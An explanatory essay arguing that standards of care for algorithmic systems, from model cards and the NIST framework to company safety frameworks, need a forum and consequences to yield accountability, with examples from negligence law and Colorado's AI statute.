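# Why standards of care do not by themselves make algorithmic systems accountable, and what else is needed

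## What a standard of care is and what accountability requires

A standard of care describes how a competent person or organisation does a certain kind of work. It may be a written procedure, a custom of the trade, a rule in a statute or a court's view of what was reasonable. Researchers, companies and professional bodies have drawn up many such standards for algorithmic systems. An algorithmic system here means software that makes or informs decisions or takes actions, together with the people and the organisation that run it. For example, a lender and its program for scoring loan applications are parts of one system. Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor, judge it and impose consequences. A standard contributes one part of that relation, so it helps to make an algorithmic system accountable but does not do so by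 itself.

A restaurant kitchen shows the difference. Suppose the owner has a rule that cooked rice goes into the fridge within an hour, and a customer falls ill after eating rice that was left out all afternoon. Because of the rule, anyone who learns about the rice can tell what the kitchen did wrong. But the customer has no way to find out, and the rule doesn't require the owner to answer her complaint, pay her medical bills or change how the kitchen runs. For that she needs a food inspector, a court, or perhaps a local newspaper.

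### Three things called a standard of care

In engineering, a standard of care means good practice. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, describe standards of care as setting the conduct and outputs that people expect of sound work. Their examples for machine learning are annotations, audits, and frameworks for the appropriate use of data. According to Xconomy's news report *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, gives computing professionals a duty to see that somebody develops such a practice where none exists yet.

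Audits are a less clear case than the other examples. *Making the Unaccountable Internet* (2022), a history of accounting on the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, classes engineering standards of care as measures that come before the event, and audits and impact assessments as measures that come after it. Both ways of classifying audits make sense, because a written auditing procedure is a standard, while carrying out an audit is an act of checking. The procedure can exist for years without anyone carrying out an audit.

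In law, the standard of care is a test of fault that courts use to decide whether a defendant breached a duty of care. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) sets out the elements of negligence: the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and the breach injured the plaintiff. Gerstner, whose analysis the paper follows, sees little doubt that a software vendor owes its customer a duty of care, but finds it much harder to decide how much care. For an "expert system", a program built to reproduce specialist judgement, she suggests the care of an expert, or at least of a professional.

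Organisations also write and publish rules for themselves, such as a company's responsible-use policy or an AI developer's safety framework. Cooper and colleagues do not separate these from engineering practice, but the distinction matters for accountability because the organisation that writes the rules is also the one bound by them. A company can loosen its own framework before a hard case arises or interpret it generously afterwards, which a defendant in a negligence suit cannot do with the court's test. The boundaries between these kinds of standards shift over time. A company's rule may become ordinary practice, and judges may then consult that practice when they decide what was reasonable.

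### Where the claim comes from

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that accountability was wearing away as computers took over tasks that people used to answer for. She identified four barriers (many contributors, tolerance of bugs, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability) and made three proposals for reversing the trend:

- keep accountability distinct from liability;
- promote a standard of care for software;
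- impose strict liability for some software, so that its producers compensate people for harm without proof that care was lacking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains why she wanted to keep accountability and liability apart. Liability is a search for someone to blame and to pay, and once that person is found, no one else has to answer for the harm. Accountability in her sense applies to everybody connected with the outcome. She wanted someone to answer for deaths and injuries, but also for malfunctions that make individuals lose "time, convenience, and contentment", which few people would take to court.

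A standard of care helps distinguish errors that count as negligent, given current norms and tools, from those that seem inevitable. This matters because developers can call almost any failure a bug, and bugs are often seen as nobody's fault. Cooper and colleagues observe that this perception changes with the state of the art. Once norms and debugging tools improve, an error that used to seem inevitable starts to look sloppy or negligent, and the programmer can be held responsible for it. Nissenbaum proposed a standard of care together with two other measures, one about who answers for failures and another about who pays for them.

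Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, took up the question again in 2022. They write that standards of care "provide a baseline against which one can evaluate deviations from expected behavior", and that people use this baseline to review particular applications and contest their legitimacy. They add that standards "do not guarantee accountability on their own". They make this remark while surveying earlier literature and support it with two citations but no argument, so readers have to assemble the argument from the rest of the paper. They come closest to stating one near the end, when they discuss robustness, meaning whether a model behaves as expected under unusual or hostile conditions. They comment that a technical claim of robustness makes the expectations explicit but leaves open when somebody ought to remedy a departure from them. The same seems true of standards of care in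 general. Identifying what is missing requires the political theory on which the paper relies.

### Actor and forum

That theory comes mostly from Bovens (2007), *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wanted a way to establish whether the bodies of the European Union were subject to accountability at all. The word had become too loose for this purpose. He compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly, as a social relation between an actor and a forum. The actor can be an official or a whole organisation. The forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. It need not have employed the actor or delegated power to it, just as a court can judge people who never worked for it.

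The actor first has to tell the forum what it did and, after a failure, usually why. The forum can then question the actor about whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. Next, it can pass judgement, for example by approving the annual accounts, denouncing a policy or condemning an official. Finally, the actor may face consequences. In the kitchen example, the food inspector demands the fridge log, asks why Tuesday's page is blank, decides that the kitchen is unsafe and can have it closed.

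The actor's obligation can be formal, as when a statute requires an agency to report to its auditors. It can also be informal, or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit. But Bovens requires the account to be addressed to someone in particular, which excludes propaganda and the general release of information to the public.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough, perhaps with a judgement at the end. Bovens includes consequences because, without the possibility of them, the actor is only providing information and commits itself to nothing. The possibility is enough for him, so a forum that has never punished anyone may still qualify. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot impose any but can be very effective in obtaining redress.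 Bad publicity can also count as a consequence. His example is Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, whose public image and career, he writes, disintegrated in the publicity that followed allegations of nepotism and corruption.

So the threshold is not especially high, but two common substitutes for accountability, transparency and consultation, still fall below it. Transparency gives a forum information to scrutinise but does not ensure that any forum does so. Consultation involves people before a decision, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what the actor has already done.

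Cooper and colleagues draw four questions from this relation. Anyone setting up accountability for an algorithmic system has to answer all four.

- Who is accountable? The answer may include people who did not directly cause the harm, such as a corporate officer or the government department that bought the system, because they can explain it or can afford to pay.
- For what? Bodily injury and damage to property are the familiar cases. Algorithmic systems add violations of privacy, unfair discrimination and manipulation, which courts do not always recognise as harms.
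- To whom? The forum may include the people harmed, lawyers and advocacy groups who act for them, and overseers such as journalists, regulators and professional societies.
- Under which circumstances? This concerns what the actor owes the forum, for example an explanation, submission to its judgement or a response to its challenges.

Bovens also asks four questions, but his last is why the actor feels compelled to give an account. The reason might be a hierarchy, a contract or a voluntary undertaking. This question is useful when the standard is a company's own published framework, because the obligation often rests on a promise that the company made freely and may be free to withdraw.

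Whether an institution counts as accountable can depend on which group it is supposed to answer to. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, cites a finding by the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane that the World Bank is remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. An AI company that reported faithfully on its safety framework, but only to its investors, would be in a similar position.

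### Accountability as a virtue

People also use "accountability" as a term of praise. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a mechanism, the relation between actor and forum, from accountability as a virtue, a willingness to act transparently, fairly and responsively. Legislators often invoke the virtue. According to a survey Bovens cites, 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006 had "accountability" in their titles, but most of them rarely used the word again. He considers both concepts worth studying, but separately, because people disagree about what counts as accountable behaviour and expectations vary with the role and the institution.

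If accountability is a virtue, then a company that writes a demanding standard and keeps to it is already largely accountable, and the claim that standards fall short looks doubtful. The relational concept lets us also ask whether anyone could make the company answer for its conduct if it did not want to, which matters more to someone the company has harmed.

Some computer scientists treat accountability as a property of the software itself. The *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (2026) records presentations that framed this property as either an ability or a right. A well-designed system can help, for instance by keeping records that a forum can inspect. But Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because they think it shifts responsibility from developers, owners and operators to the technology. In the relational sense of accountability,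 the actor is always a person or an organisation.

### The argument in premises

With those terms in place, the argument is short:

1. An actor is accountable for its conduct only if it has a duty to explain that conduct to some forum, the forum can question and judge it, and consequences may follow.
2. To judge, the forum needs a criterion, and a standard of care can supply one.
3. A standard of care can exist, and an actor can follow it or depart from it, while no forum is looking, the actor owes nobody an explanation and nothing will happen either way.
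4. Therefore a standard of care is not sufficient for accountability.

The argument depends heavily on its first premise, which is close to a definition. Someone who prefers to think of accountability as a virtue will reject that premise. But the argument does not depend on consequences, the disputed part of Bovens's account. If the first premise left them out, the conclusion would still follow, because a document does not provide anyone to ask questions either.

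Some standards come with a forum. Professional bodies lay down codes that bind their members, and Bovens notes that supervisory bodies monitor and enforce those codes through peer review. This is probably the best model for what a standard can become, but the accountability comes from the supervisory body. If that body were abolished, the accountability would end even if the code remained in force unchanged.

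The argument is harder to make about the legal test of fault, which hardly exists apart from courts. A judge who applies the test is already a forum to which the defendant must answer, and may award damages. But accountability can fail before a court applies the test. As Cooper and colleagues point out, people harmed by an algorithmic system may lack standing to sue, or the law may not recognise what happened to them as a harm. The argument is strongest for an organisation's own published rules, which need no outside forum.

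A written standard is not strictly necessary for accountability either. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, Johnson (2022) applies Bovens's account to ordinary life. A person who learns that a friend has passed on an intimate secret demands an explanation, weighs it, and may end the friendship. The criterion is the friends' shared expectation about how friends behave, rather than a written code. Accountability still requires some criterion, and a forum cannot produce one merely by asking questions. Lechterman similarly argues that accountability serves to verify compliance with standards, and that a theory of accountability cannot tell people which standards to adopt while they still disagree about them.

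A standard that is insufficient for accountability in principle might still tend, in practice, to bring about the other things accountability requires. Johnson gives some reason to think it could. She treats accountability as a social practice that develops over time, partly through demands that the actor at first ignores. For example, a citizens' group asks a factory what it is releasing into the water, and the company replies that it has no legal duty to tell them. If enough people keep asking, the belief that the company owes an answer may take hold, and regulation may follow. A published standard could speed this up, since companies find it harder to dismiss demands based on their own rules.

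A standard could also have the opposite effect. Bovens describes an "accountability trap", in which officials under frequent scrutiny get better at satisfying the forums they answer to without necessarily doing their jobs any better. A company that can point to a standard may likewise find it easier to deflect questions. Evidence of which effect is more common has to come from what happened after organisations adopted standards: whether anyone outside checked, whether the people affected could object, and whether the organisation then had to change anything.

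## What written practices let others check

Someone who wants to show that a developer did bad work first has to show what good work would have been. If nobody wrote that down beforehand, the developer can define it after the failure, and usually knows far more about the system than the person complaining. A written practice reduces this advantage because anyone with a copy can compare what the developer promised on a known date with what happened. This is the strongest argument for standards of care, and several documents now in use make such comparisons possible.

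### What the documents record

*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed a standard way to document the data used to train machine-learning models, which the field lacked at the time. A dataset's creators answer questions in seven areas, which the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) lists as motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Readers can use the answers to check whether the data suit their purpose. For example, if a children's hospital is about to buy a program trained on chest X-rays and the datasheet shows that they all came from adults, the hospital would have a reason not to buy it.

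A model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, documents a trained model. *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper about generating such cards automatically, summarises their contents as intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. A buyer can check the performance figures by running the model on a similar test. If a vendor sells the model for a purpose that the card rules out, the buyer can cite the card.

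In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, several of them then at Google, set out a procedure for audits inside a company. The auditors decide the scope, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system and reflect on the results. They judge the system against the ethical principles that the company has declared. Each stage produces records, such as a chart ranking possible failures by likelihood and severity, or a plan for reducing the risks. A reader can check these records for gaps, for example when a system was released soon after a test found a serious failure, with no plan for dealing with it. But companies rarely publish such records, so the reader is usually another employee.

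The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies to a whole organisation and groups the work under four headings: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. An organisation that uses it settles who is responsible for risks, describes each system's setting and the people it may affect, measures the risks and decides what to do about them. It can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target practice, and use the gaps between them as a list of work to do. The framework is voluntary, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes such voluntary measures as central to AI policy. NIST also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept. A reader can therefore show that an organisation fell short of its own target profile,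 but will find it hard to show that it broke the NIST framework.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models also publish safety frameworks. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The frameworks describe how the companies plan to test, monitor and control their models, mostly to address risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says a good framework would commit a company to bringing its safeguards to a matching level when a measure of a model's dangerous capabilities reaches a stated level, and to pausing development or deployment if it can't. Anyone with access to the measurements could check a commitment in that form.

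Readers can check some commitments even without such access. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for the danger of losing control of a model. A reader can check a claim like this by comparing the commitment with what the company has published. Without the commitment, there would be little basis for calling a failure to publish a violation.

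### Errors within the tolerance

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people a year for an eye disease with a program specified to be 94% accurate. At the end of the year, the hospital finds that the program was right 94% of the time, which means 600 people got a wrong result. Some of them went home with an untreated disease, and others had weeks of needless worry and further tests. An auditor who compared the results with the specification would find no deviation to report.

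If accuracy slipped to 91% the following year, the auditor would notice at once, and the hospital could demand an explanation for the 300 extra errors. It would already have agreed to accept the other 600. Nobody could tell which patients belonged to the 300 and which to the 600, since a missed diagnosis does the same damage either way. With any baseline, an auditor who looks only for deviations will miss the harm that falls within the agreed tolerance.

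Comparing a screening program's results with a 94% accuracy standard can't show whether the people who set that standard chose well. Tolerating some errors isn't necessarily a mistake, since no screening test is perfect and a program that is right 94% of the time may well be better than what the hospital had before.

They also chose what to measure. If 6% of the people screened have the disease, a program that declares everybody healthy is right 94% of the time. It meets the specification but misses every case. If the maker's model card reported missed cases separately from false alarms, any reader would see the problem. If it also broke the errors down by age or ethnic group, a reader could see whether the errors fell mostly on the same kind of people. Even then, the reader would have found a harm but not a deviation, unless the maker had promised something about missed cases or about groups.

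People can at least dispute a stated risk tolerance, but the companies' safety frameworks mostly lack one. All 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. A company that doesn't state its tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders have trouble scrutinising it. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so if they all became less careful together, the risk could grow considerably without any of them departing from its own framework.

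### Whether reading a standard changes conduct

Standards might also prevent harm earlier, by making developers more careful. Few experiments have tested this, and the two described here are from 2018 and 2020.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery on 63 students and 105 professional developers. The researchers asked participants to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. They told the other half that it was built on the ACM code, and showed them the code. Participants then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 short scenarios, such as whether to copy data onto a personal hard drive to keep working at home.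 The answers of those who saw the code did not differ significantly from the answers of those who didn't on any scenario, among either the students or the professionals.

I would be wrong to read this as proof that codes do nothing.

The participants reported intentions, which may differ from what they would do at work, and the researchers say that a larger sample might have produced significant results. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a code with a general reminder to behave well. Some scenarios left little room for improvement. In one, 32 of the 34 students who never saw the code chose to stay at work and leave the data where it was. In other fields, several earlier studies found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and others found no effect. Still, if showing developers a code strongly affected their choices,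 the experiment should have found some sign of it.

A side result suggests that knowing about a real scandal may work better. Nineteen students mentioned Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which software cheated emissions tests, and none of them said they would build test-evading software. Students who did not mention it were more willing to (p = 0.013). This comparison was not randomized, so the students who mentioned the scandal may have differed in other ways.

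Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, got a more encouraging result with datasheets. She asked 23 engineers to think aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to identify repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. She had planted several ethical problems in the task, such as a set of 171 photographs that showed mostly white people and mostly men. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Seven of those 11 raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. The four engineers who suggested replacing the dataset altogether all had a datasheet.

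The groups were very small, and a gap this large would turn up about one time in five even if the datasheet made no difference. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. Boyd also filled in the datasheet herself and stated openly that the photographs came from a source whose users were heavily white and male, whereas a company describing its own data may be less candid.

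Boyd then interviewed the engineers, and by the end all 12 without a datasheet had named an ethical issue, five of them only when she asked directly. The one participant who never named any had received a datasheet but hadn't read it. Asking engineers questions therefore brought out issues that many of them had left unsaid, and asking questions is a forum's job. However, naming a problem to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to fixing it.

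### How well developers fill in the documents

Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards and found large differences in quality, with sections on evaluation and limitations often missing or incomplete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, suggests that the gaps have persisted. More than 90% of those cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics, but several categories important for transparency appeared in fewer than half. Over 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why the model produces its outputs. The two studies differ somewhat on evaluation, possibly because a developer can name a metric without explaining how it was measured.

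*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) looked at machine-readable inventories of what goes into a model. Nearly all identified the model properly, and the largest gaps were in the fields that correspond to a model card. Only 19 inventories included energy consumption. According to the paper, counting completed fields can overestimate quality, because a completed field may contain very little useful information.

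A complete card can also be wrong. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research from 2023 that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and what others got when they used the models independently. At the hospital, such a gap would mean that the 94% in the specification was never true of its patients. The written figure is still useful in that case because the hospital can disprove it, but only by running its own test.

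Large companies do not reliably document more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall may come from the method, since the researchers changed the indicators, added companies, and gathered the information themselves for six companies. AI21 Labs is clearer evidence of decline, because it disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM scored 95, so commercial developers can disclose far more than most do.

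No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported results. A model trained on the test questions may do well on them and badly on new ones, so readers can't properly judge a performance claim without knowing the extent of the overlap.

### Whether companies keep their commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

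A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence. A company might protect its model weights well but say nothing about it, for sensible security reasons, and some of the 16 companies do little model development. The 53% is therefore a better estimate of how much an outsider can verify, which is what matters for accountability, than of how often companies kept their word. A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, because a company may have promised what it already planned to do. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because nobody created a mechanism for monitoring them or for telling the public what the companies had done.

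Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Much of the shortfall can't be put down to the state of the science, because a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%. Still, the criteria are demanding, and a young field could hardly match industries with decades of practice. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, for which Raji and colleagues had designed a procedure five years earlier.

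The wording makes many of these commitments hard to break. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. If a company says that it may consider a pause and then continues, no reader can show that it broke its commitment. The hospital example had the same problem, but here the tolerance comes from the verb. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may serve better as tools for companies' own risk management than for external accountability. However, they scored what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its text.

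Companies also revise their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on a third-party review that found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. When frameworks are published, anyone who kept the old version can compare it with the new one. But a company that loosens its framework the day before it releases a model still complies with the version in force, so critics need grounds other than the framework itself to object to the revision.

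### Would a licensed profession do better?

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology, anticipated much of this in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). By then, AI companies and research bodies had published dozens of statements of principle, many of them similar to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of protecting their patients' health and owe those patients a duty. They have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that can hold them to account. Software developers mostly work for employers, whose interests may conflict with those of the people the software affects.

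Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, proposes to create such conditions by requiring engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to train, show that they were competent and follow technical and ethical standards, and they could lose their livelihood if they fell below a minimum standard of care. Malpractice under her scheme would include, for example, the basic errors in training and testing that researchers found when they evaluated AI tools for Covid-19. Developers had produced hundreds of these tools within months, some in four weeks or less, and the researchers concluded that none were ready for patients.

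Sharma thinks that AI engineers either don't know how to build better systems or are told not to. Training could help those who don't know how, and a licence could help those given bad orders. An engineer who might lose a licence has a strong reason to refuse, as would any licensed replacement. Some engineers seem to want this kind of backing. Several of Boyd's participants wished for an independent ethics watchdog or review board, and one said, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job."

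Like Sharma, Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems. But he also warned that professional ethics directs attention to the misconduct of individuals and away from companies and their business models. Sharma answers that licensing would shift control over design from companies to engineers. That would depend on how readily engineers refused companies' demands, and on whether the profession protected those who did.

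Suppose the screening program's accuracy was only 91% because an engineer had tested it on the same images he used to train it. Under Sharma's proposal, a disciplinary board could demand his records, question him, decide that he had been careless and suspend his licence. For errors of this kind, a profession would provide the forum and the consequences that a specification lacks, provided that the board investigated complaints seriously. It might not, because Sharma would have engineers police themselves, and colleagues have the expertise to judge one another but also reasons to be lenient.

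If the program did achieve its 94%, the engineer met the standard and the board has no case against him. The profession could raise the standard, for example by requiring makers to state missed cases separately. But engineers would then be deciding how many errors patients must accept, and patients would have no say unless the profession gave them one. The executives who settled on 94%, perhaps because a better program would have cost more, need no licence and would not appear before the board.

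Even in the first case, suspending an engineer would not compensate a patient whose disease the program missed. She would probably have to sue, and the court would have to decide how much weight to give the profession's own standard.

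## How the law turns industry practice into a test of fault

Suppose the patient does sue. The program reported that her eyes were healthy, she got no treatment, and she has since lost part of her sight. Her lawyer discovers that the engineer tested the program on the images he had used to train it. To win a negligence claim against the maker, she has to prove four things:

- Duty: the maker owed her reasonable care.
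- Breach: the maker did not take that care.
- Causation: the lack of care led to her injury.
- Damage: she suffered a kind of harm for which courts award compensation.

The engineer departed from any sensible standard of testing, which helps the patient prove breach. It helps much less with causation, damage and duty, so she could still lose. If her disease was already beyond treatment on the day of the screening, a correct result would not have saved her sight, and her claim fails on causation. Another patient, whom the program wrongly reported as ill, may have spent two weeks in fear while waiting for a second test. Many courts do not compensate fright alone, so she may have no damage to prove. Duty is easier to prove for someone with a physical injury, because courts have long held that makers owe care to the people their products may hurt. Courts are much slower to find a duty when a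 stranger has only lost money.

Courts also ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that this test is harder to apply to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks in many steps. A developer can't predict which falsehood an agent will produce, and a user can't predict which steps it will take. Some legal scholars reply that a court can ask about the general type of failure, which developers do foresee. Yao accepts that this could establish a duty of care, but thinks it leaves open how to divide the fault between developer and user. A California law, AB 316, bars a related defense. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself merely by pointing out that the system acted autonomously.

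### When a whole trade does the same thing

To decide whether a defendant breached a duty of care, a court asks what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's place. The best evidence available is often what others in the trade do. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done," but that the standard is reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually meet it.

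*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic example of a court finding negligence even though the defendant had followed industry custom. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York were caught in a gale, and two barges sank. Forecasters had broadcast a warning by radio, but neither tug had a working receiver, and tug owners did not customarily supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a receiver cost little and the captains would have taken shelter if they had heard the forecast. He accepted that common practice is reasonable in most cases, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

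An AI developer that skips a safety test because its competitors skip it too is in roughly the same position as the tug owner. The claimant would still need to show that the test was available and affordable, as radios were in 1928. Evidence that even one company already ran the test would help.

Custom can also help the claimant. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a New York tenant was badly cut when his glass shower door shattered. Landlords commonly fitted safety glass by then, but his had not. The state's highest court held that a jury could treat this departure from custom as evidence of negligence, but still had to decide whether the custom itself was reasonable. So a developer that ignores a common practice, such as publishing a model card, has not automatically breached its duty.

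A standard carries more weight once legislators write it into a statute. Under a rule known as negligence per se, an American court may treat a violation of the statute as a breach in itself if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm she suffered. She must still prove causation and damage. Falling short of the NIST framework would not trigger this rule, because the framework is voluntary.

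Judges have deferred more to professions. In 1954, John Bolam broke both hips in an English hospital while doctors were giving him electroconvulsive therapy. They had neither given him a relaxant drug nor held him down, and doctors at the time disagreed about whether they should. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors reject it, and the hospital won. Under this Bolam test, doctors who follow one of their profession's accepted practices are nearly safe from a finding of breach. Courts have since narrowed the test. In 1997 the House of Lords held that courts could reject a practice that did not withstand logical analysis, and in 2015 the UK Supreme Court stopped letting the profession decide which risks patients should be told about.

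A tug owner would probably have escaped liability under the Bolam test. One reason to treat doctors differently is that judges know less about medicine than about running a tug. That reason could also apply to software developers, since judges know little about machine learning. But the differences Mittelstadt found between medicine and machine learning give courts less reason to trust developers' practices than doctors'. If Sharma's proposal to license developers succeeded, they could ask courts for the deference doctors receive, and it might then be harder for a patient to prove negligence than it is now.

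### Weighing a precaution against the loss it averts

Fifteen years after the tug case, Hand expressed the test of breach as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard to save it. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is a breach when

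B < P × L

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, P is the amount by which the probability falls.

The hospital's screening program gives wrong results to 600 of the 10,000 people it screens each year. Suppose each wrong result costs $10,000 on average, counting lost sight, later treatment and needless tests. For $1 million a year, the hospital could have specialists review the doubtful images, which would cut the errors to 200. The review would avert 400 errors:

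(600 − 200) × $10,000 = $4 million

The burden of the review is $1 million and the loss it would avert is $4 million, so omitting it is a breach. For a single patient, the review would lower the risk of a wrong result by four percentage points, which is worth $400, and her share of the cost would be $100.

So the Hand formula can show what a comparison with the specification could not, that the hospital should not have settled for 94%.

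Negligence law does not compensate everyone harmed by an error. Suppose a hospital could remove its last 200 errors by adding a further check for $3 million, but the errors cost only $2 million. The hospital can reasonably decline to add the check, so the patients who suffer those errors have no negligence claim. They bear the loss themselves unless strict liability applies or an insurer pays.

The result also depends on how much each error is assumed to cost. If a wrong result costs less than $2,500, the review would cost more than it saved, so the hospital's lawyers would have good reason to argue that most errors are harmless false alarms. Any harm that courts don't recognise counts as zero. If the loss includes future earnings, an error that blinds a surgeon counts for more than one that blinds a cleaner. Courts rarely have figures this neat, and juries usually hear about the reasonable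 person rather than about B, P and L, so the formula is more useful for identifying what is in dispute than for settling it.

Even a clear breach under the formula can leave patients without compensation. A claimant usually has to show that careful conduct would more likely than not have prevented her injury. The review would have prevented 400 of the 600 errors, so each patient can argue that it would probably have prevented the error in her case. If it would have prevented only 200, the hospital would still be careless to omit it, because it would avert $2 million of loss for $1 million. But each patient would have had only a one-in-three chance of being spared, so all 600 could lose their claims. A patient might have a stronger claim if specialists would obviously have caught the error in her scan, and some courts compensate people for losing a chance of recovery.

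### Laws that reward compliance

A company can't be sure how a court will weigh a precaution. Legislators sometimes offer more certainty through a safe harbour, a rule that fully or partly protects those who followed a named standard. The protection may be a rebuttable presumption, under which the court assumes the company took care until the other side proves it didn't, or an affirmative defence, which the company has to prove.

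The Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, but its duty of reasonable care for developers and the presumption that they had met it never took effect. The law would have required developers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If the attorney general took a developer to court, the developer would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if it had met the law's more specific duties, such as documenting the system.

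The defence was for companies that had found and fixed a violation, for example through their own testing, and that followed the NIST framework or a comparable one. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk-management guidance, explains that the company had to prove this to the attorney general, and that the law did not change claims or defences under other laws. An employer sued by a job applicant under existing discrimination law could not have used this defence.

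Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), about six weeks before the original was due to take effect. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, lists the presumption and the defences among the provisions that legislators removed. They also removed the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments. The new law instead sets more specific requirements, such as telling consumers about automated decisions and letting them ask for human review. It applies from January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it.

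Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the loss of the defences matters less than it seems, because companies need them less when their duties are clear. That is plausible, since a business can tell whether it sent a notice but not whether a judge will find its care reasonable. But a business can send every notice on time and still use a carelessly built system, and anyone the system treats unfairly then has to rely on other law. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the new law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, says that the law creates no new right for individuals to sue, though it does govern how courts divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases under existing law.

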